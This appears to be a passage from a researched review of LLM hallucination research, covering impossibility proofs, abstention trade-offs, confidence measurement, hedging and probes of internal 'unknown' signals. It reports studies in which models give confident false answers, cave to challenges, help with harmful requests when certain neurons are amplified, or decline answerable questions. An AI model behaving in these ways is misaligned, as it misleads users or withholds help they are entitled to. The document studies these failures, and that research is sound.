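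Every provable statement has a proof that a long enough search would find. A program could look for a proof and a disproof at the same time and answer when it found one. But if a statement has neither, the search never ends, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Any such rule will either stop the search too soon on some statement with a very long proof or fail to stop it on some statement with neither a proof nor a disproof. Imamura shows that letting the program run forever solves this problem, but that the same difficulty returns for harder sets of questions.

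So even with abstention, there is a limit on how large a domain of correct answers anyone can guarantee, but it applies only to infinite sets of questions. A table of answers could cover any finite list, even every question of under a thousand words, though nobody may know how to fill it in. The limit also doesn't apply to some infinite domains. For example, a known method settles every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues still list this kind of arithmetic as beyond current models because, in the worst case, the time any method needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A model that ran out of time could still abstain. Imamura describes the theorem as a worst-case result that doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

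Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering different ways to state the same problem. In one example, a patient named Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments and wants to finish as quickly as possible. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should use only the faster one, for two seconds.

If each problem of this kind comes in just one form, some program can solve them all. But the same rate can be written in many ways, such as 1, 0.999…, or a short program that calculates its digits. A system that accepts every description may have to compare two rates whose digits match as far as it has checked. If it then picks one treatment, a later digit may show that the other is faster. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any system that accepts all equivalent descriptions and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. They call this the Consistent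 Reasoning Paradox, because a system that handles only one form of each problem might never be wrong.

They also show how to write questions that a given system will get wrong. Each question includes the system's own program and, if the code is in MATLAB, is at most about 3,300 characters longer than that program. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, so a question that included all of them would be far too long for it to read. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, though it isn't clear that a neural network has such a separate part. They also argue that an AI with human-level intelligence couldn't limit the length of the questions it accepts, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of any string of zeros ending in 1, however long it was.

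A separate checker wouldn't solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checker, even one that uses randomness, can do better than a coin toss on every one of these questions. Their proof doesn't rule out a checker that is right about most of them.

Their final theorem is more encouraging. If a system has a time limit and can say "I don't know", it can accept every description and never be wrong. It either finds the answer in time, with a correct explanation, or gives up. With a long enough time limit, it will solve any problem in the collection that has a single solution. When a problem has several solutions, as Jen's would if her two treatments were equally fast, the system always gives up. The system needs the time limit because it can confirm that it has found an answer but has no general way to confirm that it never will.

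*The Missing "I Don't Know"* uses this theorem to support better rewards for abstention, but doesn't claim that today's chatbots reason consistently enough for the theorem to apply to them directly. It also notes that practical methods, such as declining to answer when confidence falls below a threshold, differ from the theorem's formal procedure. A chatbot that uses a threshold may still be confidently wrong.

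### From infinitely many errors to an error rate

These results depend on different assumptions:

| Result | Can the system decline to answer? | What is infinite? | What makes it a worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | It must answer eventually | Questions and stages of training | The truth contradicts the models' answers |
| Halting problem (Banerjee and colleagues) | No, in the version that works | Possible programs | The program does the opposite of the prediction |
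| Validity and breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | It chooses what to say, but must be able to say everything valid | Valid statements | One possible falsehood or omission counts as failure |
| Limit on coverage (Imamura) | Yes, outside the required set | Questions in the required set | It must cover every question in that set |
| Consistent reasoning (Bastounis and colleagues) | No, and errors are avoidable if it can | Descriptions of the same problems | The question uses the system's own code |

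None of them sets a minimum error rate for the questions people actually ask. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. Suppose someone numbers all possible questions, and people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 right and all the others wrong will be wrong only about once in every million questions asked.

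Suzuki and colleagues formalize this idea by proving that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and advance knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result because there can still be infinitely many errors. Suzuki and colleagues compare this to communications engineering, where errors are often considered negligible if their probability is small enough. They attribute hallucinations that cause trouble in practice to the data or the training method, and say the diagonal argument does not excuse them.

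Their argument is convincing as a reply to the proofs from computability, but "enough" data could be an enormous amount. The theorem makes no assumption about patterns in the truth, so in the worst case a model can't infer one answer from another, and its training data would have to include nearly every question people are likely to ask. Real training text falls well short of that for obscure facts, which is why the theorem on rare facts, unlike the results in the table, can give a minimum error rate for calibrated base models. A developer could add a missing birthday to the training data without violating any limit on computation, but until someone does, the model can avoid an error only by declining to answer or making a lucky guess.

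## The case that stopping hallucinations costs correct answers

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but it will lose few correct answers only if it declines mostly the questions it would get wrong. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues, of Google and Tel Aviv University, argued that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to do this, so a model that holds back most of its errors will also hold back many correct answers. They call this loss the "utility tax".

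Their claim covers short factual questions with clear answers, asked of models that can't look anything up. They focus on obscure facts, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. They argue that models have improved at such questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by recognizing which facts they lack. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, adds that confident errors keep reappearing as benchmarks test more niche knowledge.

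Yona and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. Unlike the impossibility proofs, it is about how well models perform in practice, so measurements can support or weaken it.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Several teams have found well-calibrated confidence scores in language models, but good calibration doesn't guarantee that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. On 100 questions, it can answer everything and make 40 errors, or decline everything and lose 60 correct answers. If it declines half the questions at random, about 40% of the answers it still gives will be wrong. A model that gave 100% confidence to the 60 right answers and 0% to the 40 wrong ones would be just as well calibrated, and it could decline those 40 questions and keep all 60 correct answers.

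Real models fall between these extremes. To estimate how many correct answers a typical one would lose, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They drew each answer's confidence score from one of two overlapping distributions: Beta(1.8, 1.0) for right answers, which favors high scores, and Beta(1.0, 1.3) for wrong ones, which favors low scores. They chose these shapes to resemble confidence profiles that another team had measured. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any remaining loss of correct answers had to come from the overlap.

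The resulting AUROC was 0.71. Yona and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, discarding every answer below it. By the time errors had fallen from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had lost 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would lose about 28%, and it would lose less than 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

The paper's appendix measures the error rate as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. The table below shows the figures for 100 questions. The row for an AUROC of 0.5 assumes that the model declines at random.

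| AUROC | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers lost | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if the model answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 28% | 8% |
| 0.95 | At least 71 | 5 | At most 24 | Under 5% | Under 7% |

So even after the model in the third row withholds half its correct answers, about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. Reducing that to at most one in 20 requires a much stricter threshold. With the same two distributions, the model would then answer only about 21 questions in every 1,000 and lose 97% of its correct answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions at the very top of the confidence range.

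The other losses also depend on the simulated curves. Two confidence scores can have the same AUROC but lose different numbers of correct answers at a given error rate, so Yona and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole trade-off curve. They also point out that many claimed reductions in hallucinations come only from a model declining to answer more often, which moves it along its existing curve, whereas a real improvement gives more correct answers at the same error rate.

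Results from the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested in *Nature* suggest that some recent models would lose fewer correct answers. The safeguard removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on SimpleQA and 14% of its correct answers. The simulated model, which starts from a similar error rate, would lose about 38% of its correct answers for the same reduction in errors. Gemini 3 Pro's loss was closer to what an AUROC of 0.85 would imply than to the headline figure.

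### The evidence on discrimination

Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. Their main source is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, so a change of wording doesn't count as doubt. The more the answers spread across groups, the higher the semantic entropy and the less trustworthy the answer. For example, a model that names two different targets for the drug sotorasib on different attempts is probably guessing.

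This method had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, while three alternatives scored about 0.69 or 0.70. Yona and colleagues also cite a medical study in which GPT-4 reached at most 0.79. The lowest values they cite are from *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on writing biographies. Yona and colleagues consider that task closest to the obscure facts that concern them.

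All of these models are now old, and many were small even when new. The average of 0.79 comes from versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. It barely changed between models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which fits the conjecture that size alone doesn't improve discrimination. But a simpler method, which measures how likely the model is to label its own answer "True", did seem to improve with size. Semantic entropy also can't catch errors that a model repeats consistently, so its average of 0.79 isn't an upper limit on what the model's internal signals could reveal.

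Tests of newer models give a wider range. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions in March and April 2026 and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged across models, it was 0.75 on applied and professional subjects but about 0.66 on natural science and formal reasoning.

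Some medical results are higher. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, though in a pilot of only 135 trials. AUROC didn't rise steadily with capability, since GPT-5-nano scored 0.64 and the older GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.87. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC couldn't be calculated.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) covers nearly 1,300 questions and six models that attach a probability to the option they choose. The best two, JEV 1.13 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, both scored about 0.90. If Luna answered only when it gave its choice a probability of at least 90%, it would answer 77% of the questions and get fewer than 3% of those wrong. That is better than any result in the table above, probably in part because Luna answers more questions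 correctly to begin with.

Yona and colleagues wrote that an AUROC of 0.95 was far above what any reported method had achieved on questions that depend on knowledge. On multiple-choice medical questions, methods now come fairly close to that figure. But an answer chosen from a list is easier to judge than an obscure name or date recalled from memory, so these results don't refute the conjecture for the questions it was meant to cover.

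### Have models become more aware of their limits?

Cacioli also tests the claim that models have mostly just learned more. A newer model's AUROC can rise because it assigns low confidence to errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. To separate the two, Cacioli gave the newer model the questions that its predecessor had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

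AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model gave better answers. It got 83% of the 321 questions right, and its confidence hardly fell on those it still missed. Yona and colleagues describe this pattern.

Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.71 to 0.80, but the newer model corrected only 35% of the 80 questions. On the rest, average confidence fell from 89 to 81. Cacioli reads this as a real gain in self-monitoring. Part of it may be general caution, since confidence also fell on the questions that Opus 4.5 corrected. At least one family of models therefore seems to have become better at detecting its own errors, though AUROC then stayed flat through Opus 4.7 while accuracy kept rising.

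### Hedging instead of declining

To avoid losing correct answers, Yona and colleagues propose letting the model answer and say how sure it is, since they count only confident errors as hallucinations. They compare this to trusting a doctor, who doesn't know everything but distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a possibility still being tested.

Adding a hedge to every answer would tell the user nothing. They therefore ask for "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of each claim matches the model's internal confidence in it. They measure internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly:

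confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim

They then estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only from its wording. They call this decisiveness, and for a response with a single claim:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 gives 3 July as Kalai's birthday, and eight of ten repeated answers contradict it, so its confidence is 0.2. If a flat "3 July" sounds 95% certain, the answer's faithfulness is only 0.25. Faithfulness rises to 0.9 if the model instead says "It might be 3 July, but I'm far from sure" and this sounds 30% certain, although the date is still wrong.

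This goal seems easier to reach than eliminating errors, because a model only has to indicate how consistent its own answers are, even if it doesn't have the correct one. Developers can also check this without an answer key.

Current models' wording is still far from matching their confidence. On a version of the measure that gives equal weight to every confidence level, they typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that their wording is unrelated to their confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but because so many wrong answers had no hedge, hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

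Training a model to hedge well is difficult. Because the facts it can recall change during training, a fixed set of examples may teach it to say "I don't know" about facts it can recall, or to sound sure about facts it can't. It may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its internal confidence.

Even when a model states its confidence as a number, that number may not measure how likely its answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUROC for correctness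 was 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. A hedge based on stated confidence might therefore mostly indicate how likely the model is to keep its answer.

Yona and colleagues think awareness of uncertainty matters even more once a model can search. A model with search needn't store every fact, but it still has to decide when to look something up and what to do when a web page contradicts its own answer. If it can't judge its own knowledge, it will search unnecessarily or fail to search when it should.

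### Does this solve the problem or redefine it?

The simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 shows what hedging would change. Instead of declining 59 questions out of 100, it could answer them with a hedge:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 36 | 5 |
| Hedged | 39 | 20 |

The user gains 39 correct answers that a stricter model would have withheld, along with 20 wrong ones that carry a warning. This helps someone who can check a date or try a suggested fix. Someone who can't has to ignore all 59 answers or accept that about a third are wrong, and is no better off than with a model that declined to answer.

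So the trade-off remains, contrary to what Yona and colleagues suggest, but the proposal lets the user decide how to make it. That is often sensible, because the user knows more than the developer about how much harm an error would do. But the model's weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones still limits how useful the hedges can be, and five of the plainly stated answers are still wrong.

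Hedging can't fix those five errors, and only better knowledge would help. Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes with real internal confidence "honest mistakes", and accept that they would still be hallucinations under the new definition. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it every time, and would then get a perfect faithfulness score for stating it without hedging. In the medical benchmark of decision models, between 1.7% and 10.8% of answers with a stated probability of at least 90% were wrong, depending on the model, which gives some idea of how common such mistakes are.

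Kim and colleagues found that the confident errors that remain after a model has had a chance to express doubt can be especially hard to catch. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. At first, 36% of the questions the models got wrong were confabulations, which no rewording corrected. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%. Detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, up from about a third.

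The share of wrong answers that were semantic illusions, the errors that rewording the question can correct, was about the same with the invitation (64%) as without it (62%). A model may give the same wrong answer each time a question is worded the same way, so asking it in several different ways might reveal uncertainty that repeating it wouldn't.

Yona and colleagues address the worry that focusing on hedging would distract developers from making models more accurate. They argue that companies already have strong reasons to add knowledge to their models, and that hedging is meant for the gaps that remain. They also expect plenty of room for ordinary improvements in newer areas, such as understanding images.

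### Whether users act on hedges

Hedging helps only if people respond to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study in which researchers knew which of an AI partner's messages were wrong and added hedges to exactly those. People accepted 34% of the wrong messages, down from 59% without hedges. Their acceptance of correct messages didn't change significantly.

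The results were less clear when the hedges came from the AI's own uncertainty. These hedges appeared on 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong messages and by 18 points on correct messages overall, but neither change was statistically significant. The study was too small to show that such hedges have no effect. It does suggest that people pay attention to hedges, and that misplaced ones can make them doubt correct answers too. If a model is poor at telling its correct answers from its errors, users would then reject some of the correct answers it gives.

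Users may also prefer an assistant that sounds sure, as Wei Xing argued about abstention. Yona and colleagues respond that they aren't asking for hedges in creative work, and that a model can flag one date or one line of code without filling a long answer with qualifications. That would annoy users less, but customers might still choose the less cautious product.

### Whether better methods could remove the tax

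The most direct challenge to the conjecture is that models may already represent the difference between their true and false answers, and that researchers haven't yet found a good way to detect it. If so, an AUROC of 0.79 reflects the limits of the method more than those of the model, and a better method could stop hallucinations while losing fewer correct answers, without any change in the model's knowledge.

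Yona and colleagues accept that this search is worthwhile and might ease the trade-off. But they doubt that a single representation of truth covers all obscure facts, partly because methods for detecting truth inside a model often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite work in which models learned to report deliberate violations but not hallucinations, which they take as a sign that the models can't represent those errors internally. They add that longer reasoning makes hallucinations worse, but this evidence is weaker than they suggest, because one of the studies they cite found that reasoning models with full post-training became more accurate.

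## Do models carry internal signs of what they do not know?

Yona and colleagues' conjecture about lost correct answers depends on whether a model has an internal sign that it lacks an answer. A model that invents a birthday may have such a sign and answer anyway. Hallucination would then be a failure to act on that sign, which training could correct. If no such sign exists, training can only teach the model to decline whole classes of question, such as those about obscure people, including questions it would have answered correctly.

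Researchers can look for these signs because they can read every number a network computes. As a model processes a question, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the hidden state, such as whether the answer will be wrong. A successful probe shows only a correlation. To test for causation, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes, a method called steering.

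A model could carry a sign that it doesn't recognize the subject of a question, that the question has no answer, or that the answer it is about to give is false. Only the last would let it withhold all its hallucinations, but most of the evidence is about the first two.

### Recognizing a name

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude declines to answer by default. Its researchers broke the hidden states of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. A group of "can't answer" features became active, and Claude apologized instead of naming a sport. Any question from a user activates these features, so they stay on unless something turns them off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names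 and known answers suppressed them, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

Recognizing a name can also wrongly suppress a refusal. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher. For Karpathy, several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined. Claude seems to have answered because it recognized the name, although it couldn't name one of his papers.

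This is the most detailed account of a single hallucination, but it covers only a handful of prompts. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects. Under this account, switching on the unknown-name features should have made Claude decline the Jordan question, but it didn't, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

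Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active for only one group, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

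Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Turning up the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity feature weakens the links through which later layers normally retrieve facts about a name, which may explain these effects.

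Autoencoders trained on the base model had revealed both features, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behavior, which should encourage people who see hallucination as a failure of control.

However, the pushes were about twice the size of the hidden state. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) distinguishes features that can steer a model from features that the model actually uses, and takes these two features as a test case. Ferrando and colleagues have some evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-entity feature, because refusals also fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to it.

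Recognizing a name is also easier than recognizing a wrong answer. When Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions a chat version of Gemma had attempted, the best feature they found separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, at the low end of the range Yona and colleagues consider typical.

### A few neurons among hundreds of thousands

Gao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for signs of error in individual neurons, the basic computing units of a network (*H-Neurons*, December 2025). They asked six models general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the key words of its answer. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from these measurements,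 with a penalty that pushed the weights of most neurons to zero.

The classifiers kept fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and in Gemma 3 4B only about 35 of 348,000. They identified hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy on new questions from the same set (chance is 50%). Classifiers using the same number of random neurons scored 56–68%, which suggests that some of the information is spread widely through the network. The original classifiers also scored above chance on biomedical questions (66–76%). On questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine, they scored 72–97% in five models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where classifiers using random neurons scored higher.

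Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when challenged and help with harmful requests. They concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. If so, the neurons' activity reflects a model's tendency to answer anyway more than its lack of knowledge.

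To find out when the neurons arise, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers trained on chat models to the matching base models. The classifiers predicted errors well above chance in all six. Post-training had also changed these neurons less than most others. Gao and colleagues see this as support for Kalai and colleagues' argument that hallucinations originate in pretraining. The results are good evidence that the signal exists before post-training, but they don't test the theorem on rare facts, because a base model could contain such a signal whatever caused its errors.

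In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search with stricter checks on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They could still detect hallucinations from a small number of neurons. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on general trivia, eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions, and four gave only 0.63 on questions from the web. Cavus and colleagues report larger gaps over chance than the original study on two of the three sets, but they compare their AUROC with the original's accuracy. On the closest matching measure, their Gemma classifier did better than the original on biomedical questions (92% against 71%) and worse on trivia (71% against 77%) and web questions (63% against 71%).

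The method finds neurons that predict hallucination, but many others would probably have done just as well. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. A penalty that pushes most weights to zero tends to keep one member of a correlated group almost arbitrarily. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets of neurons changed considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

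Cavus and colleagues' intervention results are less encouraging than their summary suggests. Switching off the nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They say this confirms a causal effect, since the drop was statistically significant. But if switching off "hallucination neurons" reduced hallucination, we would expect accuracy to rise or stay level. Their grading method counts refusals as wrong, so some of the drop may come from new refusals, and they didn't test whether the change damaged other abilities. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

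### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Even a reliable internal sign leaves open why a model answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, published in September 2026, address that question by measuring which way a model leans just before it writes its first word. At that point the model has a score for every token it could write next. Nguyen and colleagues collected tokens that begin an abstention, such as the openings of "Unsure" and "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as beginning an answer. They then defined a margin:

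Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

If the margin Δ is zero or more, the model leans toward answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question, and it answered. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Some questions were answerable. The others had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing.

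The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. But it favored an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. The opposite error was at least as common, since the margin favored abstention on 32% of answerable questions in the held-out data. As a group, these models were poor at telling the two kinds of question apart, rather than simply too inclined to answer.

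#### Finding the components

A model's final hidden state is a running total. Each component, either an attention head (which moves information between words) or a block of neurons, adds something to it. The margin can therefore be split into contributions from individual components:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here κ is a remainder that does not come from any component, and each v is positive if its component pushes toward answering and negative if it pushes toward abstaining.

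To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each one, adjustable from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to close every gate and once with pressure to open every gate. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Components whose gates followed the pressure both times made little difference.

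The components that resisted make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2% to 12% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. When a model is given an unanswerable question, contributions toward answering build up through roughly the first 80% of its layers, whether or not it ends up answering. The total then falls sharply if the model abstains, but if it answers, the total keeps rising for longer and the later correction is too small to reverse it.

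#### Changing the components

Nguyen and colleagues tested this account by amplifying the two groups of components by factors of up to three:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, so the components affect the decision. But each reduced one kind of error and increased the other, and the sum of the two error rates stayed between 61% and 63%. A developer could get much the same result by moving the threshold for abstaining.

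At much larger factors, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstention, while the abstention-promoting ones never eliminated wrongful answers, even at a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the corrective signal is inherently weak. But at such factors, one component's output overwhelms everything else in the network, so the test provides little evidence about normal operation.

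Removing components also shows that it is too simple to say that early components push models to answer and later ones weakly hold them back. Without the abstention-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse (17.1% against 7.8%), as expected. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more (31.7% against 3.4%), although it was expected to make them abstain more. It cut the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. This is because the gates select components that contribute more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so these components carry much of the information that distinguishes the two.

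The best evidence that models contain information they don't use comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier that used the same number of components from outside the circuit scored about 69%. The circuit-based classifier also cut wrongful abstention from 32% to 12.7%, so its improvement didn't come simply from abstaining more often. Summing the contributions into a single margin evidently loses useful information.

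The classifier also beat the margin on two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, in all ten models and in two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Its average advantage on those sets was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on the original benchmarks.

These results may not apply to birthdays a model makes up, because nothing in a question about a birthday shows whether the model has stored the date. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions.

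### Signals in the question

A probe can also appear to detect ignorance when it is really detecting features of the question. If a model usually fails on questions that mention recent years, a probe can predict its errors by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty, not the model's hidden state.

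Kazei tested three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions covered obscure facts that were probably in the training text, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, and others covered events after the training cutoff. The probe beat the best text-based classifier at predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point advantage for Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise.

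When the task was to predict whether Qwen's answer would be *right*, the advantage shrank to about three points or less. Kazei's explanation is that the hidden state must encode a refusal the model is about to produce, but need not encode whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the outside world.

Llama did better on two other sets of factual questions, where its probe beat the text-based classifiers by 25 and 21 points. Qwen's advantage on the first set was only 4.4 points. When moved to a different set of questions, the Llama probe kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome, but the Qwen and Gemma probes mostly failed to transfer. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did little better than the smaller one. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included teaching it to refuse questions it had answered confidently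 but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Three model families are too few to establish the cause, but post-training may strengthen the internal signal as well as the model's tendency to act on it.

Kazei also steered Qwen toward refusal. Strong steering made nearly all its wrong answers begin with words like "As of", the usual start of a refusal, but only 30% of the replies became refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, worked equally well. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all the right answers intact. The direction Kazei found therefore controls how a reply begins, not whether the model can recall the fact.

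Qwen also differs from Claude in that it normally attempts an answer, while Claude refuses by default. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff. Kazei searched more than 32,000 features for one that marked Qwen's invented answers and found none. Wrongly suppressing a default refusal can explain a hallucination in Claude, but not in a model that has no such default.

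*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that probes can detect hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model that reads the text. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in a benchmark they weren't trained on. The reading model has no access to what the model that wrote the text has stored, so the probes must be detecting something about the text. Probes on a model's own hidden states could succeed for the same reason, unless researchers rule that out, as Kazei tried to. However, *Grounding Probes* relies largely on one benchmark and doesn't measure how much better a probe on the original model would do.

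### False answers that resemble memories

The most serious evidence against a general sign of falsehood comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure woman named Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association, since Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. The same association helps it correctly answer a question about where he studied.

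To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model to complete more than 12,000 factual statements. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. Otherwise, they called it unassociated. The results for Llama were:

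| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 16% | 84% |
| AUROC of probes on hidden states | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Share refused after training to refuse this kind | 33% | 82% |

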